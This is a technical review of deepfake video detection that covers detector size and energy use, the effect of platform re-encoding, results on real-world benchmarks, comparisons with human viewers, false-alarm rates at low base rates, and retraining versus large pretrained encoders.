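*Adaptive Gated Deepfake Detection for Low-Resolution and Resource-Constrained Environments* (Sen, Laurie and Hasan, 2026) reports running times for AdaGate-DF, a detector that scores single images. A small gating network first measures qualities such as resolution, blur and compression, so that clear images go through only a few layers of the main network and poor ones go through all of it. On an L40 server card, with batches of 32 images at 224 × 224, the detector took 0.14 milliseconds per image on Celeb-DF and 0.25 on FaceForensics++. These are averages over a batch, and a whole batch takes 4.5 to 8 milliseconds.

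On Celeb-DF, the gate lowered AdaGate-DF's AUC to 93.7%, from 97.1% when every image went through the full network. ShuffleNetV2, an existing small network, reached 99.9%. On FaceForensics++, AdaGate-DF scored 51.6%, close to guessing, and labelled every image fake. Sen and colleagues don't report how many images took each route, so it is unclear how much computation the gate saves.

### Checks on a phone

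For an app that runs on the phone, the main limits are storage and memory. A detector built on CLIP's image encoder takes up 1.2 gigabytes before compression. Battery use may matter less for occasional checks. Li and colleagues report that a detector compressed with DeFakeQ took 25 milliseconds per frame on an Android phone and drew 87 milliwatts. At that rate, 32 frames would take 0.8 seconds and use about 0.07 joules, roughly a millionth of a typical phone battery's capacity. The power figure seems low for a phone processor and may cover only part of the work, but even at 50 times that power, a single check would use a negligible share of the battery.

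The mobile version of MoDA shows how much accuracy a smaller model can lose:

| Version | Memory | Time per frame | AUC | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.6 GB | 7.6 ms | 96.9% | 2.3% |
| Mobile | 164 MB | 2.0 ms | 75.6% | 6.7% |

The times appear to come from the RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation card, so they don't show how fast the mobile version runs on a phone. The paper suggests using the mobile version to screen videos before the full model checks them. It doesn't report the mobile version's recall, but the AUC (0.756) must be at least the recall multiplied by the share of real videos classified correctly (0.933), so recall can't exceed 0.756 / 0.933, or 81%. Screening at that threshold would therefore miss at least 19% of fakes, and the full model would never check them.

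### An optical processor

Kashani and colleagues use light for the last part of the calculation. A digital network, the encoder, turns 12 frames from each video into a pattern. A spatial light modulator, a display that delays light by a different amount at each point, shows the patterns for 15 videos side by side. Laser light reflects off the display and spreads out on its way to a sensor with two detection areas per video. If the "fake" area is brighter than the "real" one, the system labels the video fake.

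The modulator ran at 60 patterns a second, which would allow at most 900 videos a second if the encoder and camera could keep up. Accuracy was 97.8% on Celeb-DF, the dataset used for training. The 21,000 reported test cases are repeated samples of frames from only 210 videos.

The energy saving is smaller than it first appears:

| Part | Energy per video (millijoules) |
|---|---|
| Digital encoder | 178.2 |
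| Optical decoder | 1.4–4.1 |
| Digital decoder with similar accuracy | 37.4 |

Replacing the digital decoder cuts decoding energy by at least 90%, but total energy by only about 16%, because both versions need the encoder. For ten million videos a day, the saving is about 0.1 kilowatt-hours. The optical figures also assume a modulator running at 120 to 180 patterns a second, two to three times as fast as the one in the experiment. With a smaller encoder that uses 39.4 millijoules, the total saving would be closer to 45%, but there would be more false alarms.

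*Optical Processor Focuses on Deepfake Videos* (Optics & Photonics News, 2026) reports that the optical processor uses about a tenth of the energy of the best digital detector. By the preprint's figures, a saving that large is possible only for the decoder. On a harder set of face swaps, the article reports 89.0% accuracy without extra optical layers and 95.8% with two, while the preprint reports about 77% and 88%.

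### What the makers of deployed detectors disclose

Security companies reveal much more about what their products do than about the models inside them. Bitdefender sells RealCheck, a phone app that checks videos containing speech. Users can upload files of up to 100 megabytes or link to public videos of up to five minutes, and 200 checks a month cost $4.99. Uploading suggests that the analysis runs on a server, in which case the phone's storage and battery barely limit the model. The product's FAQ doesn't give the model's architecture, size or accuracy.

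Trend Micro offers a detector for video calls on iPhones and iPads, which must have 4 gigabytes of available memory. The user starts it during a call and shares the screen with the app. The setup instructions don't describe the model or its accuracy. The maker of X-PHY, another detector for live calls, writes on Product Hunt that it runs entirely on the device, but gives no model details there. Without a model size, a named test device and an error rate, buyers can't compare either product with published detectors.

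Some services disclose more. *The MeVer DeepFake Detection Service* (2022) describes a pipeline that divides a video into shots, finds faces in selected frames and groups matching faces. It drops groups that appear in fewer than 20% of a shot's frames, which removes many false face detections. It then averages the predictions of five models. TrueMedia's *Tools* page, from Georgetown University, describes combining several detectors with human checks and lists video support as still to come.

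*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) gives the most detailed account, describing two video models from the company BitMind. The general model has about 1.12 billion parameters, and a second model, for videos of people, has about 1.45 billion. The second decodes the video, samples about 16 frames, crops the faces with MTCNN and combines several large networks. The weights are not public, but at four bytes per parameter the second model's would take up 5.8 gigabytes, more than 200 times as much as SFMFNet. BitMind limits the number of frames rather than the size of the network, which is reasonable for a server but would rule out most phones.

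## How accurate detectors are on real-world video

A detector cheap enough for a platform to run may still fail on the videos people upload. Platforms alter the files they receive, which can damage the traces a detector learned to find. Many fakes also come from software that didn't exist when researchers collected the training videos.

### What a platform does to a video

Platforms re-encode uploads to save storage and bandwidth, usually with a codec such as H.264. The encoder divides each frame into blocks. For most blocks, it stores only the position of a similar block in another frame and a rounded correction. Under strong compression, small corrections round to zero and the block becomes a plain copy. This removes fine texture and can remove faint flicker. Every few seconds the encoder stores a complete frame, and the slight change in quality at that point can make a real video appear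 to flicker.

Other steps do different damage:

| Step | Effect within frames | Effect between frames |
|---|---|---|
| Re-encoding | Removes fine texture, adds block edges | Removes small changes, adds jumps at complete frames |
| Resizing | Blurs detail, including the seam around a swapped face | Shrinks movements |
| Frame-rate change | Little, unless the software blends frames | Skips or repeats frames |
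| Cropping | Removes background and sometimes part of the face | Adds movement if the crop follows the speaker |
| Overlays | Cover parts of the face, add sharp edges | Add shapes that move independently of the face |

Resizing a video from 1,080 to 480 lines shrinks a two-pixel jump to 0.9 pixels. Converting 24 frames a second to 30 by repeating frames makes every fifth difference between neighbouring frames zero.

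Compression also adds its own artifacts. *Compressed Deepfake Video Detection Based on 3D Spatiotemporal Trajectories* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows forged faces in which compression has blurred the teeth and the edges of the lips, so its artifacts overlap with those of the forgery. In still images, JPEG compression works in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, and a detector can mistake the block edges for signs of forgery (*Pay Less Attention to Deceptive Artifacts*, 2025).

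Montibeller, Shullani and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap*, measured the combined effect of re-encoding and resizing. They trained four image networks, including Xception and ResNet-50, on FaceForensics++ and tested them on copies shared through Facebook and YouTube. The networks recognised real videos about as well as versions trained on shared video, but missed many more fakes. Tests with videos uploaded to Facebook, YouTube and BlueSky in 2025 gave similar results.

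Larger models can also lose accuracy when videos spread through social media. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested two multimodal language models, which process video as well as text, in five configurations trained to detect generated video. In a simulation of that spread, the average share of fakes they caught fell from 46.0% to 1.4%.

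Re-encoding alone can be much less harmful. *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) applies the same compression to real and generated videos. Its detector had an average AUC of 97.1% on one dataset at H.264 setting 23, and stayed above 92% on another at setting 28. Both settings compress video far less than the setting of 40 used for FaceForensics++ LQ.

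### Which small detectors are most exposed

Detectors that subtract one frame from the next are probably the most vulnerable to compression, because it changes the small differences they measure. Repeated subtraction is riskier still, since it amplifies noise. Networks that use an image's fine noise are also vulnerable. STIL, which uses frame differences, was only about four points less accurate on FaceForensics++ low-quality (LQ) video than on high-quality (HQ) video, but it had been trained on LQ video.

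The first-stage detector that scores motion vectors has a different problem. When a platform re-encodes a video, the encoder calculates new vectors, which depend on its settings as well as the movement in the video.

CAST doesn't rely on frame-to-frame flicker, but it still needs detail within frames. TALL already shrinks its frames, so resizing should affect it less, but it did relatively badly on heavily compressed video. This ranking is inferred from how the designs work, not measured.

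FaceForensics++ LQ may also exaggerate the damage from compression. Chen and colleagues measured how much visual information compressed videos kept from their originals, with 1 meaning no loss. Copies shared on social networks scored 0.80, while LQ copies scored 0.48.

### From benchmarks to social media

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,036 videos that people flagged as possibly AI-manipulated in 2024, on social media or through the detection service TrueMedia.org. Trained annotators labeled 964 fake and 1,072 real. When the lead annotator rechecked a sample, 6.6% of the new labels differed from the originals.

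The researchers tested three published video detectors as released, then fine-tuned them on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. These are the AUCs:

| Detector | Datasets from its original paper | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | 96 | 63 | 82 |
| FTCN | 87 | 50 | 71 |
| StyleFlow | 95 | 51 | 56 |

Before fine-tuning, FTCN, which has 26.6 million parameters, did no better than guessing. GenConViT, which combines convolutions with a transformer, missed half the fakes and wrongly flagged 31% of the real videos. The best of six commercial video models had an AUC of 79%. The paper reports an average fall in AUC of 50%, but the average calculated from the scores in its table is about 41%.

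The collection is probably harder to classify than a random sample of uploads, because people tend to submit a video for checking when they can't tell whether it is real. It also contains kinds of fakes that the older datasets lack. The released detectors' accuracy was 31% lower on videos that mix real and fake faces, and 17% lower on videos with changes outside the face, such as altered objects.

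Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested detectors on 173 political videos that had circulated on social media since 2018. Twelve academic detectors, all trained on the same dataset, reached accuracies of about 78% to 83%. The published rates are consistent with a test of 132 fakes and 28 real videos, on which a program that labelled everything fake would score 82.5%. If so, none of the twelve correctly labelled more than seven of the 28 real videos. The highest AUC among the twelve was 73.7%.

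The commercial tool Hive Moderation tended to label fake videos real. Lin and colleagues' figures imply that it missed 93 of 141 fakes and got 29 of 32 real videos right, although they describe it as tending to label real videos fake.

### People against detectors

*Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (Hasan, Saha and colleagues, February 2026) compared ten detectors with human viewers. The study used 320 silent five-second clips, half high-resolution and half low-resolution. One eighth of the clips were real, and the rest came from seven groups of face-animation and face-swapping methods. Each of 271 participants rated 20 clips on a five-point scale from "definitely computer generated" to "definitely taken by camera".

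Human ratings averaged an AUC of 93.1%, while the detectors scored between 49.7% and 72.5%. The gap was widest for AniFaceDiff, a 2024 method, on which people scored 99.4% and no detector exceeded 56.1%.

This comparison somewhat favours people, because each clip's human score averages the ratings of about 17 viewers. Averaging cancels many individual mistakes, so one person would do worse. All ten detectors score single frames, so the study doesn't show whether comparing frames would have helped.

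Several networks of known size appear in these two studies:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | AUC, political videos (Lin and colleagues) | AUC, animated and swapped faces (Hasan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MesoNet | 0.03 | – | 49.7 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 19 | 72.2 | 64.2 |
| Xception | 20.8 | 60.1 | 68.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.8 | 67.4 | – |

A detector's size doesn't predict its rank by accuracy. EfficientNet-B4 and Xception are about equally large, and each came first once. ViT-B/16 has more than four times as many parameters as either but ranked between them. MesoNet was the worst detector in its study, but a variant of similar size scored 62.0%, close to EfficientNet-B4. The political set has only 28 real videos, so an AUC near 70% has a standard error of about five points, which is too large to reliably rank detectors with similar scores.

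### Why fully generated video is harder

In a fully generated video, the generator makes the face and its surroundings together, so there is no seam around the face to detect. The clearest faults may be in the hands, the background or the way objects move, and cropping the video to the face removes most of these.

Flicker is less useful too, because a video generator usually produces many frames together. According to *EA-Swin* (2026), videos from 2023 and early 2024 still often had inconsistent frames and unrealistic motion, but newer systems such as Veo 3, Sora 2 and Kling have greatly narrowed the visible gap with real video.

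Shykula and colleagues tested two detectors that compare frames, both trained on FaceForensics++. They fared worst on video from commercial generators:

| Detector | AUC, Celeb-DF++ | AUC, open-source generators | AUC, commercial generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFD-FCG | 94.3 | 57.4 | 34.5 |
| PwTF-DVD | 92.3 | 70.5 | 48.3 |

DFD-FCG did much worse than guessing on commercial video. The two groups of generators aren't perfectly matched, because only the open-source group includes official statements and videos that start from a real frame. The loss of flicker can't be the whole explanation, because seven single-frame detectors also fell to between 44.0% and 69.7% on the full dataset.

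Detectors designed for AI-generated content also perform poorly on videos from new generators. Liang and colleagues used nine generators to continue scenes from the first frame of real crisis footage. Seven conventional detectors had scored between 67.6% and 98.6% on public datasets, but their average AUCs on the new videos were between 43.9% and 57.3%. On videos generated from text alone, the seven averaged 33.4%. This may be because real crisis footage is often shaky and compressed, while generated video looks clean.

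In tests by Ma and colleagues on eleven mostly commercial generators, the lightweight temporal shift module averaged 56.1%, while VideoSwin, a larger video transformer, averaged 52.5%. The temporal shift module's scores ranged from 29.0% to 71.5% depending on the generator, a far larger difference than the one between the two networks' averages.

Knowing whom a video is supposed to show can make detection more accurate. *ExposeAnyone* (2026) presents a method that learns how a particular person's face moves during speech. It reached an average AUC of 94.4% on Sora 2 videos of three public figures, where earlier detectors failed, and it also performed well on compressed video. But it needs a model of each person, so it can't screen uploads showing people it hasn't been trained on.

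People have lost much of their advantage on these newer videos. Viewers in the study by Shykula and colleagues recognised 52.6% of the fakes, compared with 74.5% on Celeb-DF++. They recognised 76.0% of the real videos, so they still did better than guessing overall. Liang and colleagues found that reviewers identified 68.6% of videos from open-source generators but only 40.7% of those from the commercial generator Seedance 2.0. On 633 fakes that had fooled all five reviewers, the seven conventional detectors averaged an AUC of 47.5%.

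### What false alarms mean for a platform

Suppose that people upload a million videos and 0.1% of them are fake. That makes 1,000 fakes and 999,000 real videos. A detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real videos produces 950 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so only about 9% of its flags are right. Here is what happens when either rate improves:

| Fakes caught | Real videos wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
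|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 97% | 1% | 970 | 9,990 | 8.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9.1% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |

Catching every fake would barely change the share of flagged videos that are fake. Cutting false alarms by 90% would raise that share to almost half and reduce the number of flags to review from 10,940 to 1,949.

This difference may barely change AUC, which is the detection rate averaged over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. Rates below 1% make up a hundredth of that range, so two detectors that differ only there can't differ by more than one point of AUC. The tenfold cut in false alarms could therefore add less than a point, while a two-point gain could come entirely from thresholds that flag a third of real videos.

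Miyachi and Uys report that BitMind's general video model has an AUC of 82.2% on 814 clips from Deepfake-Eval-2024, slightly above the best commercial result from the original study. But with the threshold set to flag 1% of real videos, the model catches only 23.6% of fakes. On the million uploads above, it would find 236 fakes and raise 9,990 false alarms, so about 2% of its flags would be correct.

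Papers should therefore report the share of fakes caught at a fixed low false-positive rate, such as 1% or 0.1%, as well as AUC. They also need enough real videos to measure that rate. The BitMind test had 429, so a 1% false-positive rate corresponds to about four videos. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector's false-positive rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 real videos, even if the detector flagged none of them as fake.

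The result also depends on how common fakes are, which nobody knows precisely. Hany Farid, an expert on digital forgery, estimates that half of widely viewed online content is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (October 2026). If half of uploads were fake, 99% of the first detector's flags would be right. But Farid's estimate covers widely viewed content of all kinds, and most uploads never reach a wide audience.

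### Retraining small models often

One response to new fakes and changing platforms is to keep the detector small and retrain it regularly. Retraining works well for handling the processing that platforms apply to videos. Montibeller and colleagues recovered much of their networks' lost ability to catch fakes by fine-tuning them on 280 shared videos for each forging method. Fine-tuning on videos they had processed on their own computers to imitate the platforms worked about as well in most cases. To imitate a platform, they uploaded a sample of videos, estimated the compression and resizing settings from the results, and applied those settings to other videos. They recommend at least 30 uploads for each resolution.

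Fine-tuning on Deepfake-Eval-2024 raised FTCN's AUC by 21 points but StyleFlow's by only five. Most new video generators use diffusion, and Chandra and colleagues also found that fine-tuning narrowed the accuracy gap between videos that looked diffusion-generated and the rest from 21.3% to 5.4%. Videos altered outside the face remained difficult to detect. The training and test videos came from the same year and sources, so the gains would probably be smaller on the following year's fakes.

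Miyachi and Uys followed a detector over several months. They tested successive versions of BitMind's general video model on fakes from recent generators, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1:

| Version | AUC |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | 86.4 |
| January 2026 | 90.4 |
| April 2026 | 93.6 |

The November version was not trained on videos from any of these generators, while the later versions were trained on other videos from them. The versions may also differ in architecture, so newer data may not explain all of the gain. In a separate test, the April version detected 80.0% of about 17,000 fakes made more than two months after its release. That test included no real videos, so it did not measure false positives. Miyachi and Uys work for BitMind, but the company has made its testing software public.

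Retraining a small network takes little computation, but someone has to collect or generate the new fakes. Shykula and colleagues needed about 440 hours on H200 graphics processors to make 1,626 five-second clips with open-source generators. Retraining on the wrong generator's clips can also make a detector worse, so a platform would need fresh examples from many generators, whatever the size of its detector.

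### Using larger pretrained encoders

The other response is to start from a larger network whose pretraining covered far more than faces. GPT-5, a general-purpose model, had the highest video AUC in the study by Lin and colleagues, at 85.3%. It missed 37% of the fakes but, going by the published rates, wrongly flagged only two of 32 real videos. It may not have relied on the picture alone. Lin and colleagues point out that paid models can search the web, where fact-checkers have already written about many political deepfakes.

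*Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) adapted standard pretrained networks to the still images in Deepfake-Eval-2024 and reached 81% accuracy, close to the best commercial tool's 82%. An earlier test of the same approach scored 18 points lower. The improvement came from better training settings, so it is weak evidence about how model size affects accuracy.

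A detector's accuracy on DF26 depends heavily on its encoder. The single-frame detector GenD scored 69.7% with Perception Encoder, 54.7% with DINO and 54.2% with CLIP. Effort, another detector built on a large pretrained encoder, scored 44.0%. Input size can also matter, as the Qwen encoder gained accuracy from larger frames.

BitMind combines several encoders because each misses different kinds of fakes. In a test on about 97,000 images, Miyachi and Uys found that the combination had an AUC of 93.4%, only 1.2 points above the best single encoder. But every single encoder did badly on at least one of the 31 kinds of fakes, while the combination scored at least 85% on all of them. DINOv3, for example, scored 21.1% on face swaps from FaceForensics++. Combining encoders into a larger model helped less when picture quality was poor. On another set of images, reducing the pictures to 128 pixels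 lowered the combination's AUC from 93.6% to 79.9%.

Deepfake-Eval-2024 provides the closest comparison between using a very large model and fine-tuning on suitable data. BitMind's video model, with about 1.12 billion parameters, scored 82.2% without training on that collection. GenConViT's score rose from 63% to 82% after fine-tuning on roughly 1,200 of the collection's videos. Fine-tuning therefore brought an older detector level with a very large, newer one. Neither is accurate enough to flag uploads on its own. Even after fine-tuning, GenConViT labelled 17% of real videos as fake.
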